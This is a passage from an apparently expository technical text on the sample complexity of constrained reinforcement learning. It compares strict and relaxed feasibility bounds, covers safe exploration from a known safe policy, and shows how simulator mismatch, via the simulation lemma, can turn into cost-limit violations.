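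Δ = ε(1−γ)ζ.

With ε = 5, γ = 0.99 and ζ = 10, this is 0.5. The theorem of Vaswani and colleagues divides it by 20, which gives a margin of 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 100. Their proof outline divides it by 40, which would give 0.0125. The figures here follow the theorem.

The learner now has to estimate costs to within the margin, and ε is no longer accurate enough. Substituting Δ for ε in the yardstick gives

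SA / ((1−γ)³ Δ²) = SA / ((1−γ)⁵ ζ² ε²).

In the example, the strict bound gives 4 × 10⁹ samples, a hundred times the relaxed figure. The ratio between the two rates is the square of 1/((1−γ)ζ), which is the full cost scale, 1/(1−γ), divided by the room below the limit, ζ. Here the scale is 100 and the room is 10, so the ratio is 10². An earlier strict bound by Bai and colleagues, converted to the same scale, has one more factor of 1/(1−γ) and would give 4 × 10¹¹ samples.

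Much of the fifth power in the strict rate comes from measuring ε and ζ in absolute units. If they are written as fractions of the full scale, here 5% and 10%, the relaxed rate becomes SA/((1−γ)ε²) and the strict rate becomes SA/((1−γ)ε²ζ²). Both then grow only in proportion to the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), and the strict rate is larger by a factor of 1/ζ².

### How the room below the limit drives the numbers

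The table shows the example for different values of ζ. The relaxed figure is 4 × 10⁷ samples in every row.

| Slater constant ζ | Margin below the limit | Samples for strict feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.125 | 1.6 × 10⁸ |
| 10 | 0.025 | 4 × 10⁹ |
| 1 | 0.0025 | 4 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.1 | 0.00025 | 4 × 10¹³ |

If the safest policy has a cost of 10 and a regulator lowers the cost limit from 20 to 11, ζ falls from 10 to 1. The learner then needs a hundred times as many samples to meet the new limit with the same guarantee on reward. The margin in the table allows only for errors from finite sampling and a finite number of rounds, not for differences between the simulator and the real environment.

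If the user runs the relaxed algorithm with ε = 5 but enters a limit 5 points below the real one, the policy is guaranteed to stay within the real limit after only 40 million samples. However, when ζ is 10, this 5-point margin can reduce the attainable reward by up to half, in addition to the usual error of 5. The extra samples required for strict feasibility allow a smaller margin and so a higher reward. A user who can accept a lower reward may prefer the 5-point margin because it needs fewer samples.

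The algorithm uses ζ to set the margin, and the learner can estimate ζ if it is unknown. Vaswani and colleagues do this by looking for the policy with the lowest cost, ignoring reward. They start with a rough estimate and halve the possible error each round, stopping when the gap between the estimated cost and the limit is at least nine times that error. The resulting estimate is within 20% of the true ζ and takes about SA/((1−γ)³ζ²) samples, or 10 million in the example.

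The omitted constants are large. For an overall failure probability of 5%, the constants and logarithms in the proofs raise the relaxed figure from 4 × 10⁷ to about 10¹³ and the strict figure from 4 × 10⁹ to more than 10¹⁶. In the explicit formula of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, the constant and logarithm multiply the basic rate by about 4,600 for one constraint, 100-step episodes and ε = 0.2. Theorists choose such constants to make a proof work for every possible problem, and they rarely try to make them small. The rates are therefore useful for predicting how the number of samples grows when ε, ζ or the horizon changes, but they are a poor guide to how much simulation a given task needs.

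### Why no algorithm can avoid the extra cost

Vaswani and colleagues proved that no algorithm can remove the dependence on ζ, and they explain why with a choice between two actions. The risky action has a reward of 1/(1−γ) and a cost of d + ζ, and the safe action has a reward of 0 and a cost of d − ζ. The best policy picks each action half the time and earns 50 when γ = 0.99.

Suppose the learner knows everything exactly except the cost of the safe action, which it overestimates by 0.5. The fair coin then seems to break the limit, so the learner picks the safe action more often. If ζ = 10, it does so 51.3% of the time, and its reward falls to 48.7. If ζ = 1, it does so two-thirds of the time, and its reward falls to 33.3, a loss of almost 17 points. In general, the loss is about 1/(4(1−γ)ζ) times the error. A cost error of the order of ε(1−γ)ζ is enough to make the best policy look infeasible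 and reduce the learner's reward by an amount of the order of ε. If the learner underestimated the cost instead, it would take the risky action too often and exceed the limit.

The full proof turns this into a search problem. The problem is like a factory with S machines that have A settings each. A running machine earns a reward of 1 per step until it breaks down, after which it earns nothing and incurs the maximum cost at every step. Running a machine raises the expected cost somewhat above the limit. Leaving all the machines off earns nothing but keeps the cost ζ below the limit, so the best policy mixes the two. A reference machine has a single setting, which is slightly more reliable than the normal settings of the others. In some versions of the factory, one setting of one other machine is even more reliable than the reference machine.

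The better setting hardly changes the reward directly, because the machine runs only a little longer, so a learner without constraints could ignore it. But it also lowers the expected cost, so a constrained learner can run the machine more often without exceeding the limit. That raises the attainable reward by order ε. A learner with a strict guarantee therefore has to find the better setting if it exists.

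In the example, again ignoring constants, a normal setting has about a 1% chance of breaking down at each step, and the better one has a 0.995% chance. After 4 million samples of one setting, the learner should expect about 40,000 breakdowns at the normal rate and 39,800 at the lower rate. The count varies by about 200 by chance, so with fewer samples the learner can't tell the two apart. It has to check 1,000 settings, so it needs 4 billion samples in total, which matches the upper bound.

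The result holds when γ is close enough to 1 and ε is small enough. It describes the worst case, and many problems are easier. In most of these easier problems, no single transition probability determines how much of the limit a policy can use.

### Features instead of a table

The tabular bounds are too large to be useful when there are millions of states. In *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, Liu and colleagues instead describe each state-action pair by k numerical features. They assume that the reward, the cost and the probability of every next state are weighted sums of these features. Tian and colleagues make a weaker assumption for their local simulator, one that concerns only expected future rewards and costs.

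The learner again samples a core set of roughly k pairs, but this time it chooses them in advance so that their features cover those of all other pairs well. It needs the generative model to sample them because ordinary episodes may never reach the chosen pairs. The rest resembles the tabular algorithm, in that it penalizes cost with a weight λ and solves a series of ordinary problems, but it does not estimate a kernel. The solver's guarantee applies to the combined reward r − λc and gives little information about the cost alone, so the algorithm estimates the cost of each new policy separately.

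Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples is

k² / ((1−γ)⁴ ε²) for relaxed feasibility, and

k² / ((1−γ)⁶ ζ² ε²) for strict feasibility.

Neither bound depends on the number of states, and the ratio between them is the same as in the tabular case. Liu and colleagues only conjectured a lower bound for strict feasibility in 2025, but the version they published in 2026 proves that every algorithm needs at least k²/((1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²) samples in the worst case. The upper bound for strict feasibility is therefore too high by at most a factor of 1/(1−γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99.

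For unconstrained problems, a method by Kitamura and colleagues removes this last factor by choosing the core set according to how much the value function varies. The method is hard to extend to constrained problems because the value function changes whenever the weight on the cost changes, so the learner would need a new core set and new samples in each round.

The linear bounds are lower than the tabular ones only when the number of state-action pairs, SA, exceeds k²/(1−γ), where k is the number of features. With 20 features and γ = 0.99, that threshold is 40,000 pairs, so the tabular bounds are lower for the example with 1,000 pairs. Liu and colleagues also apply their framework to tables and recover the rates of Vaswani and colleagues without estimating a kernel, but only for ε up to about (1−γ)². At γ = 0.99, that limits the error to about 0.0001 on a scale of 0 to 100.

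### Long-run averages instead of discounted totals

Some systems, such as a wireless network with a limit on its average power use, run indefinitely, and their operators care about the average cost per step. Discounting suits these systems badly because it gives almost no weight to anything after the first few hundred steps. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, by Wei, Li and Yang, gives the corresponding sample complexity bounds for the average-reward setting.

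Without a discount factor there is no effective horizon, and two other quantities take its place. The transient time B is the expected number of steps before the system settles into the states that it will keep revisiting. The bias span h measures how much a good starting state is worth compared with a bad one, in total reward or cost over the long run. The number of samples is

SA(B + h) / ε² for relaxed feasibility, and

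SA(B + h) / (ζ² ε²) for strict feasibility,

where ε and ζ now refer to averages between 0 and 1. These are the discounted rates in fractional units, with B + h in place of 1/(1−γ). With 1,000 pairs, B + h = 100, ε = 0.05 and ζ = 0.1, they again give 4 × 10⁷ and 4 × 10⁹.

The algorithm solves a discounted problem with γ so close to 1 that the discounted total, multiplied by 1−γ, almost equals the average. In this example, the effective horizon is 32,000 steps for the relaxed version and about 2.6 million for the strict version. Applying the discounted bounds directly at these horizons would give a far higher number of samples. The proof avoids this by using B and h to bound how much returns can vary.

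The user has to supply more information than in the discounted case. The algorithm needs upper bounds on B and h that hold for every deterministic policy, including bad ones the user would never choose. For strict feasibility, it also needs a positive lower bound on ζ. The proof also assumes a condition on the variance of discounted returns under every deterministic policy. In a real system, a single policy that gets stuck for a long time in a rarely visited part of the state space can make B very large.

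Wei, Li and Yang also prove that the factor of 1/ζ² is unavoidable in the average-reward setting. The part of their lower bound that involves h applies to every algorithm, but the part that involves B applies only to algorithms that sample all state-action pairs equally often. An algorithm that samples the most informative pairs more often might therefore beat that part of the bound.

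## Learning in the real environment without an exact simulator

A learner without an exact simulator has to collect its data by acting in the real environment. It can sample a state only after reaching it, but in tabular problems this requires almost no extra data. Safety is the bigger problem, because the standard sample bounds apply to the final policy, and a learner can meet them even if it broke the cost limit in many training episodes.

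### The same rates, counted in episodes

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, study tabular problems with episodes of H steps. Their learner has only online access and, up to logarithmic factors, needs

SAH³ / ε² episodes for relaxed feasibility, and

SAH⁵ / (ε² ζ²) episodes for strict feasibility.

These rates match the generative-model rates of Vaswani and colleagues, with H in place of the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), but they count episodes instead of queries. A query returns one transition and an episode contains H, so the learner observes SAH⁴/ε² transitions in the relaxed case and SAH⁶/(ε²ζ²) in the strict case. The extra factor of H arises because Liu, Li and Yang let the transition probabilities change from one step of the episode to the next, so the learner has to estimate H kernels instead of one. A learner with a generative model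 would have to do the same.

With 100 states, 10 actions, H = 100, ε = 5 and ζ = 10, the rates give 40 million episodes for relaxed feasibility and 4 billion for strict feasibility, ignoring constants. At one episode a minute, a robot would need about 76 years to complete 40 million episodes.

In the worst case, no online algorithm can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors. For relaxed feasibility, this follows from a lower bound for unconstrained problems. For strict feasibility, Liu, Li and Yang adapt the generative-model lower bound for discounted problems to episodic ones. This bound also applies online, as any generative-model lower bound does.

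### Bonuses, a shifted limit and batches

A learner with a generative model can sample every state-action pair equally often, but an online learner needs an incentive to visit unfamiliar pairs. The algorithm of Liu, Li and Yang provides one by adding a bonus to each pair's reward and subtracting a similar bonus from its cost. Both bonuses shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of visits. A rarely tried pair therefore appears to have a higher reward and a lower cost than it probably does, so the learner seeks it out. If the pair turns out to be bad, the learner stops visiting it once the bonuses have shrunk enough.

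Subtracting a bonus from the cost makes policies look safer than they are. For strict feasibility, the algorithm compensates by planning with the tighter limit d − Δ, where Δ = εζ/(2H) (0.25 in the example). For relaxed feasibility, it plans with the looser limit d + ε/2. In both cases, it adjusts a weight on the cost and solves a series of unconstrained problems, much as the generative-model algorithm does.

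The algorithm updates its estimated kernel only when the number of visits to some state-action pair at some step of the episode has doubled, and each update uses only the data collected since the previous one. The example has 100,000 combinations of state, action and step. Each combination's visit count can double about 25 times in 40 million episodes, so the algorithm makes at most about 2.5 million updates.

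The learner updates in these batches to make the proof work. Here too, the same data are used to choose and evaluate a policy, so the proof covers every possible pattern of visit counts at once. If the learner updated after every episode, the number of patterns would grow exponentially with the number of episodes. Earlier online proofs used a cruder argument that introduced an extra factor of S.

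### How safe episodes cancel unsafe ones

After the last episode, the algorithm returns a mixture that gives equal probability to every policy it has used. Strict feasibility requires the average cost of this mixture to be within the limit. The learner has run every one of these policies in the real environment, including some that were unsafe. Those could have caused real harm during training, which would not happen in a simulator.

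Liu, Li and Yang measure safety during training by the cumulative violation. If πₖ is the policy in episode k and [x]₊ means x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, the cumulative violation over K episodes is

[ Σₖ (C(πₖ) − d) ]₊.

Suppose the delivery robot, with its limit of 1%, takes the fast route on its first trip and the slow route on its second. The expected crash rate is half a percentage point above the limit on the first trip and half a point below it on the second. The sum is zero, so the cumulative violation is zero, even though the first trip was too dangerous. A stricter measure adds up only the excesses:

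Σₖ [C(πₖ) − d]₊.

By this measure the robot has a violation of half a percentage point, and no number of safe trips afterwards can reduce it.

The 2026 bounds cover only the measure that allows cancellation. For strict feasibility, and leaving aside constants, logarithms and the error from solving each planning problem approximately, the sum of the differences is at most

√(SAH³K) − KΔ.

The first term covers excess cost while the learner's estimates are still poor. The second subtracts Δ per episode because the algorithm plans with the tighter limit. The total subtracted offsets the first term once K reaches SAH³/Δ², and substituting εζ/(2H) for Δ gives the strict rate, up to a constant. The proof relies on safe later episodes to offset unsafe early ones, so it does not guarantee that any particular episode is safe. Before the first episode, the algorithm sets the estimated cost of every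 policy to zero and the estimated reward to the maximum, so nothing prevents it from choosing even the most dangerous policy.

The algorithm also requires the learner to know ζ and the reward and cost of every state-action pair in advance, although Liu, Li and Yang state that their results extend to unknown rewards and costs. Their discussion of related work describes the method as building on a known safe policy, but the algorithm does not use one.

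Other researchers have adopted the stricter measure. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) uses a method whose current policy converges, so the guarantee does not depend on averaging over all policies. This takes far more data. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) reduces the number of episodes needed from order ε⁻¹⁴ to order ε⁻⁶. Even at the better rate, halving ε multiplies the number of episodes by 64, compared with 4 for a mixture. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) goes further and adds up the excesses at each step, so a step below its limit cannot offset a step above its limit in the same episode. The methods in all three papers still allow violations during learning.

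### Staying within the limit from the first episode

A learner that must never exceed the limit needs to know at least one safe policy before it starts. Suppose the robot's operator knows that the slow route leads to a crash on 0.5% of trips but knows nothing about the fast route. The robot can take the fast route on one trip in 200, chosen at random, and stay within the limit of 1% even if that route always leads to a crash. Once data from those trips show that the fast route's crash rate is at most 2%, the robot can take it on one trip in three. As the estimate approaches the true 1.5%, the share approaches one half. The robot's expected crash rate is within the limit on every trip.

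Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, use the same kind of slack in a general tabular problem. Their algorithm adds a bonus to the reward of unfamiliar actions to encourage the learner to try them, and another to their cost to make them look more dangerous. It repeats the known safe policy until the inflated estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit. From then on, it picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose inflated cost is within the limit. With high probability, the policy used in every episode has an expected cost within the limit.

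Theorists measure the price of this caution by the regret, which is the total reward the learner gives up compared with following the best safe policy from the start. If the known policy's cost is m below the limit, the main term of the regret is

H³ √(S³AK) / m.

It grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues also consider a learner that knows some policy achieves a given low cost, but not which policy. Their second algorithm keeps the cumulative violation below a fixed bound, regardless of the number of episodes, though episodes below the limit can again offset episodes above it. In the example with 100 states and m = 10, the bound is about 10¹⁵, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. No episode can exceed the limit by more than 100, so any algorithm would satisfy this bound for about the first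 10¹³ episodes.

Later work reduced the regret of learners that start from a known safe policy. *DOPE* (2021) removed a factor of √S, and *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) removed a further √H, which leaves a main term of H²·⁵S√(AK)/m. Setting the average regret per episode equal to ε turns this into

S²AH⁵ / (m² ε²)

episodes. If the known policy is the safest one possible, m equals ζ, and this is S times the strict rate of Liu, Li and Yang. In return, every policy that the learner runs is within the limit. A user with a single machine can therefore draw one policy from the final mixture without the risk of drawing an unsafe one.

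The extra factor of S may be an artifact of the proofs. A better argument removed a similar factor from the generative-model bounds. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) also reaches the conclusion in its title for a learner that knows a safe policy and explores before it learns the reward.

A known policy that is only just safe makes learning slow. If the operator knows only a route with a crash rate of 0.99%, the robot can take an unknown route on just one trip in 10,000. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, show that the learner should then look for a safer policy before it tries to earn more reward. Their algorithm finds one with at least half of the largest possible margin, ζ, after about 1/(mζ) episodes, and it stays within the limit throughout the search. It then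 uses the new policy as its fallback. Leaving out factors that depend on the size of the problem, the regret is

√K/ζ + 1/(mζ).

A small initial margin m therefore causes a one-off loss and does not slow all later learning. Zuo and Stradi prove that no algorithm that is safe in every episode can improve on this dependence on K, m and ζ, except by logarithmic factors.

The known safe policy often comes from engineers. For a self-driving car, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, suggest using a conservative rule-based controller that obeys strict speed limits and prioritizes avoiding collisions. They extend safe exploration to tasks with several competing rewards. If the learner knows a safe policy but not its exact cost, their method estimates the cost cautiously and keeps every episode within the cost limit.

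### A barrier for neural network policies

These algorithms are tabular, so they can't learn from camera images. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, instead adjust the parameters θ of a policy such as a neural network, without a simulator. Their method climbs the gradient of

R(θ) + η log(d − C(θ)),

where η is a small positive number. The logarithm changes little while the cost is far below the limit, but it falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit, so the gradient pushes the policy back. At each update, the learner runs a batch of episodes to estimate the reward, the cost and their gradients. It then limits the size of its step according to how close the cost is to the limit.

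The learner has to start from a safe policy with a known margin. With high probability, every later policy is also safe, and the last one is close to the best after about ε⁻⁶ samples. The best comparable method without a simulator needs about ε⁻⁴, but it keeps only the average cost over training within the limit. Part of the difference arises because small errors in the distance to the limit, d − C(θ), distort the gradient badly when that distance is small. The number of episodes needed for a given accuracy grows with the fourth power of 1/(d − C(θ)), so halving the distance requires 16 times as many.

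The proof rests on demanding assumptions. Near the constraint limit, some small change to the policy must always lower the cost at a guaranteed rate. The policy must also stay random enough to keep exploring, and softmax policies, a common type, fail this condition as they become deterministic. If the network cannot represent a good enough policy, an error remains however long training lasts. For a single constraint, the full bound also contains a factor of 1/(1−γ)²², which is 10⁴⁴ at γ = 0.99. In a small gridworld experiment, the method stayed safe without manual tuning, while Ni and Kamgarpour had to tune the step sizes of two rival methods by hand to keep them safe.

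### An inexact simulator as a guide to exploration

Many engineers have only an inexact simulator, and a policy trained in it can fail badly on the real system. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the simulator to learn how to explore instead. In one test, a robot arm had to push a puck to a target. The policy that solved the task in simulation failed in all six real trials. When the researchers transferred a set of varied exploratory policies and let the robot learn from the data these collected, it succeeded in all six.

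Exploration requires less precision than the task itself. To get the puck to the target, the arm has to push with the right force, which it won't learn from a simulator with the wrong friction. But almost any push moves the puck and shows how it really slides.

Wagenmaker and colleagues make this comparison exact for problems in which k features describe the transitions. They assume that the simulator's transition probabilities are within β of the real ones in total variation distance at every state, action and step. They construct a simulator and two possible real environments, both within β of it, that require different policies. A learner that follows the simulator's best policy with some random actions mixed in needs on the order of 2ᴴ episodes to tell the two environments apart, because it hardly ever reaches the states where they differ.

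Their own algorithm works in four stages:

1. In the simulator, find a set of policies that together cover all the features at every step of the episode.
2. In the real environment, follow one of these policies up to a random step and then act at random until the episode ends.
3. Fit a value function to the real data and derive a policy from it.
4. Run both this policy and the simulator's best policy in the real environment, and keep the better one.

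The random actions are necessary because even a small difference in transitions can change which features matter. The simulator's exploratory policies may therefore miss states that are important in reality, but the number of further steps needed to reach those states grows only logarithmically with the problem's size. Random search over so few steps takes a polynomial number of episodes, whereas searching over the whole episode takes an exponential number. The algorithm can reach any accuracy ε with a number of real episodes proportional to k²H¹⁶/ε⁸, up to logarithmic factors.

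The theorem requires β to be at most λ/(64kHA³), where λ measures how well exploratory policies can cover the hardest-to-reach feature. Since λ cannot exceed 1/k, β must be below 0.000005 even with two features, two actions and 100 steps. With β that small, the simulator's best policy loses at most 0.1 points of reward in the real environment, on a scale from 0 to 100. The proved exponential advantage therefore applies only to recovering that loss. The puck experiment is better evidence that the idea is useful, although it consists of six trials on one task.

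None of this limits safety cost. The algorithm tries to reach every state it can and then acts at random, and a safety constraint would restrict both behaviors.

In *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) study a simulator that has gone out of date. If a shop keeps placing its old order and sells out, the retailer learns that everything sold, but not whether a larger order would have sold too. A simulator updated with such data may never capture the change in demand. Parikh and colleagues therefore let the operator try other actions on a random sample of shops for a fixed period, within a budget for lost reward. In simulations of vending machines, such experiments did best in most scenarios where stocking mistakes were expensive and demand had shifted at many machines. The budget limits the loss computed in the simulator,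 so the real loss can be larger. It also does not cover a separate safety cost.

### Simulator guidance with a cost limit

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) prove a result with a cost limit. Safe exploration requires a known safe policy, which they obtain using the simulator. Their method, SOOPER, assumes a known bound on the simulator's error at every state and action, and a cautious policy that stays within the cost limit in every environment consistent with that bound.

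In the real environment, the learner follows a more ambitious policy and tracks the cost so far. Before each action, it adds to this a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and following the cautious policy from then on. If the total would reach the limit, it switches to the cautious policy. For example, with a limit of 25 and a cost so far of 15, the learner may take an action if the estimate is 8, but not if it is 11.

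Between episodes, the learner improves the ambitious policy in a model it has fitted to the real data. Simulated episodes end whenever the cautious policy would take over, and the learner then receives only the reward that the cautious policy is guaranteed to obtain. It therefore learns to avoid takeovers when it can get more reward without them. A bonus for visiting uncertain states makes it collect data that reduce the need for takeovers later.

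Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode satisfies the cost limit, and that under their smoothness conditions the regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. They also tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres to reach a goal. In five repetitions, starting from a policy trained in a simulator, the car roughly doubled its reward and satisfied the constraint throughout training. The proof requires the true dynamics to lie within the learner's estimated range of uncertainty. In the experiments, Wendl and colleagues estimated that range from the disagreement among several neural networks, which does not guarantee that the range contains the true dynamics.

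## How simulator error becomes a safety violation

A policy can stay within the cost limit in a simulator and exceed it in the real environment, even if the two differ by only a tenth of a percentage point at each step. Small differences add up over an episode, and a single one may lead to a failure that lasts until the episode ends. Optimization makes this worse because a learner searching a simulator for high reward tends to find the places where the simulator is too favourable.

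### What can differ

Roboticists call the difference between the two environments the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes it as many smaller gaps, and most of the examples in the table come from that survey. The example of missing state variables comes from *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States* (Deng, Li and Hanna, 2026).

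| What differs | Example | Do theorems usually allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | A draining battery weakens the motors, but few simulators model batteries | Yes |
| Initial states | Simulated episodes start with objects at exact positions and speeds that nobody can reproduce | Sometimes |
| Observations | Real depth cameras lose data at the edges of objects, while simulators often add only simple random noise | Rarely |
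| Action timing | Real motors respond late, and messages to them arrive late or not at all | Rarely |
| State variables | A simulator tracks a walking robot's position and velocity but not its joints | Rarely |
| Cost function | A simulator registers every collision exactly, while a real robot may not sense them all | Sometimes |

Surveys of sim-to-real practice cover most of these gaps. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into observations, actions, transitions and rewards, as researchers on language-model agents do. Theoretical papers usually cover fewer. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only the dynamics differ between the simulator and the real environment. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) also lets the initial states differ. *Generalization Across Observation Shifts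 in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is an exception, with bounds that allow rewards, dynamics and observations to differ at once.

A theorem about dynamics can cover some of the other differences if the modeller adapts the problem. If a motor carries out each command one step late, the next state depends on the previous command, and adding that command to the state restores an ordinary transition kernel. Camera noise works like an occasional wrong action. If independent noise at each step changes the policy's action once in 1,000 steps, the worst-case effect on cost is about the same as from a 0.001 error in the transition probabilities.

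Missing state variables are harder to deal with. Deng and colleagues trained policies for a small humanoid robot in a simulator that treats it as a point with a position and a velocity. The real robot's state takes about 30 numbers. A stable robot and one made unsteady by a sharp turn can have the same position and velocity but need different actions. What happens next depends on what the robot did before, so no transition kernel over the simulator's states describes the real robot correctly, and tuning the simulator's parameters can't fix this. Deng and colleagues instead used real data to learn corrections that depend on the history of states and actions.

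### From one-step errors to total cost

When a simulator and the real environment differ only in their dynamics, the simulation lemma bounds how much a policy's return can differ between them. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the lemma to Kearns and Singh's 2002 work on exploration. It is normally stated for rewards, but the same proof works for costs.

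Let P⁰ be the simulator's transition kernel and P the real one, and suppose the total variation distance between them is at most β for every state and action. Both environments have the same costs, between 0 and 1 per step. For a fixed policy, let V⁰(s) and V(s) be the expected discounted cost from state s in the simulator and in reality. Let D be the largest difference between V and V⁰ in any state.

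The policy incurs the same expected cost on the current step in both environments, so any difference comes from what follows:

V(s) − V⁰(s) = γ E[ Σ (P − P⁰) V⁰(s′) + Σ P (V(s′) − V⁰(s′)) ],

where the sums run over next states and the expectation is over the policy's action.

The first sum is the effect of landing in the wrong state on this step. The error moves at most β of the probability from some next states to others, and future costs lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so the effect is at most β/(1−γ). The second sum is the effect of errors on later steps, which is at most D. Together these give

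D ≤ γβ/(1−γ) + γD,

and solving for D gives the lemma:

| C(π) − C⁰(π) | ≤ γβ/(1−γ)²,

where C⁰(π) is the policy's cost return in the simulator.

The effective horizon appears twice because an error can occur at any step and affect the cost of every later step. At γ = 0.99, the lemma multiplies β by 9,900.

Errors in the simulator's costs or initial states shift the total cost less than transition errors of the same size. If the cost is wrong by up to 0.001 at every step, or the distribution of initial states is off by 0.001, the total shifts by at most 0.001/(1−γ), or 0.1. A transition error of that size can shift it by 9.9. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same comparison for rewards and concludes that reward errors are less severe than transition errors. This comparison assumes that the errors are equally large, but a cost error can be much larger than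 0.001. If a designer overlooks a hazard and gives it a cost of 0 instead of 1, a policy that spends the whole episode there has a real cost 100 points above its simulated one.

### A failure that the simulator never shows

An example environment has two states, safe and failed. In the simulator, the system always stays in the safe state, which has no cost. In reality, it moves from the safe state to the failed state with probability 0.001 per step. Once it fails, it stays failed and incurs a cost of 1 per step.

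The simulated cost is exactly 0. In reality, the system is still safe after t steps with probability 0.999ᵗ, so its expected cost at γ = 0.99 is

Σₜ 0.99ᵗ (1 − 0.999ᵗ) = 100 − 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 9.0.

The simulation lemma gives an error bound of 9.9, which is close to the actual error here. If the cost limit is 5, the policy looks completely safe in the simulator but exceeds the limit by 4 in reality.

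Lobel and Parr prove that no pair of environments with the same β and γ can differ by more than this one. Their tight bound is

1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−β)).

The simulation lemma gives a larger bound because it adds another β of misplaced probability at every step, even after most of the probability is already misplaced. Lobel and Parr instead track the remaining overlap between the two state distributions. At least a fraction 1−β of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1−β)ᵗ remains after t steps.

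The tight bound matters when β is large. At β = 0.05, the lemma gives a bound of 495, although the cost can't exceed 100, and the tight bound is 83. For small β the two are almost equal, so the tight bound improves little on the lemma when the simulator is fairly accurate.

These figures are far larger than the safety margins in the sample-complexity theorems. In the earlier example with ζ = 10, the strict algorithm used 4 billion samples and aimed 0.025 below the limit. Even if that whole margin were available for model mismatch, it would cover only

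β = 0.025 × (1−γ)²/γ ≈ 0.0000025,

or about 2.5 in a million. Nobody could easily confirm that a simulator is this accurate. To conclude with 95% confidence that the real failure probability in the two-state example is below 2.5 in a million per step, an engineer would have to observe about 1.2 million steps without a failure. At one step a second, that would take two weeks, and it would establish the accuracy of the simulator in only one state.

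### Three parts of a violation

The amount by which a trained policy exceeds the real limit has several sources. Write Ĉ(π̂) for the policy's cost in the model that the learner estimated from simulator samples, and d′ for the limit it planned with. Then

C(π̂) − d = [Ĉ(π̂) − d′] + [C⁰(π̂) − Ĉ(π̂)] + [C(π̂) − C⁰(π̂)] − (d − d′).

The first bracket is the optimization error, which remains because the algorithm stops after a finite number of rounds. The second is the sampling error, the third is the effect of mismatch, and the last term is the margin below the limit.

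In the algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues, the bound on optimization error shrinks as 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, and the bound on sampling error shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of samples per state-action pair. Neither T nor N appears in the bound on mismatch. Methods that train neural networks usually draw new samples for every update, so more simulation can reduce both optimization and sampling error, but it does not bring the simulator's kernel closer to the real one.

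In the example with γ = 0.99, and ignoring constants, 40,000 samples per pair give a sampling error of about 5. If β is 0.001, mismatch can add another 9.0, so the real cost may exceed the estimate by up to 14. This possible excess falls to 9.5 with 4 million samples per pair and to 9.05 with 400 million. Using 10,000 times as many samples therefore reduces it by about a third.

This is why a constraint that holds throughout training may fail on deployment. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) starts from this problem. The training curves can't show the failure because every cost they plot comes from the simulator.

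### Lowering the limit

If the user knows a bound on the mismatch, they can require the policy's cost in the simulator to be at most d − Δ, where Δ = γβ/(1−γ)². Its real cost is then at most d. Tangri and Calliess likewise allow the limit used in the simulator to differ from the real one.

The price is a loss of reward. As with strict feasibility, replacing the simulator's best policy with the safest one on a fraction Δ/ζ of runs is enough to meet the lowered limit, and it reduces the reward by at most

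Δ / (ζ(1−γ)).

The best policy under the lowered limit earns at least as much as this mixture. The table shows the largest possible loss at γ = 0.99, where rewards lie between 0 and 100.

| Transition error β | Reduction in the limit Δ | Largest reward loss, ζ = 10 | Largest reward loss, ζ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.099 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 99 | 20 |
| 0.005 | 49.5 | no policy qualifies | 99 |

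When Δ is close to ζ, the mixture consists almost entirely of the safest policy, and the guarantee on reward is too weak to be useful. If Δ exceeds ζ, no policy meets the lowered limit in the simulator, even though many may be safe in the real environment.

The delivery robot is in this position if its operator knows only that the simulated crash rate on each route may be wrong by up to one percentage point. The limit on the simulated crash rate then has to fall from 1% to 0%, which rules out even the slow route, whose simulated rate is 0.5%.

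The table compares policies within the simulator. The loss can be about twice as large when measured against the best safe policy for the real environment. The simulator may overestimate that policy's cost by up to Δ, in which case the learner gives up more reward to get below the lowered limit. Rewards also shift between the two environments. With β = 0.0001 and ζ = 10, the possible loss rises from 10 to about 20. Lobel and Parr note a similar doubling for unconstrained problems, where an error can make the best policy look worse than it is and another look better.

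The user also has to get β from real data or from an engineer's knowledge of the system. Methods that plan for a set of possible kernels need similar information.

### Errors that do little harm

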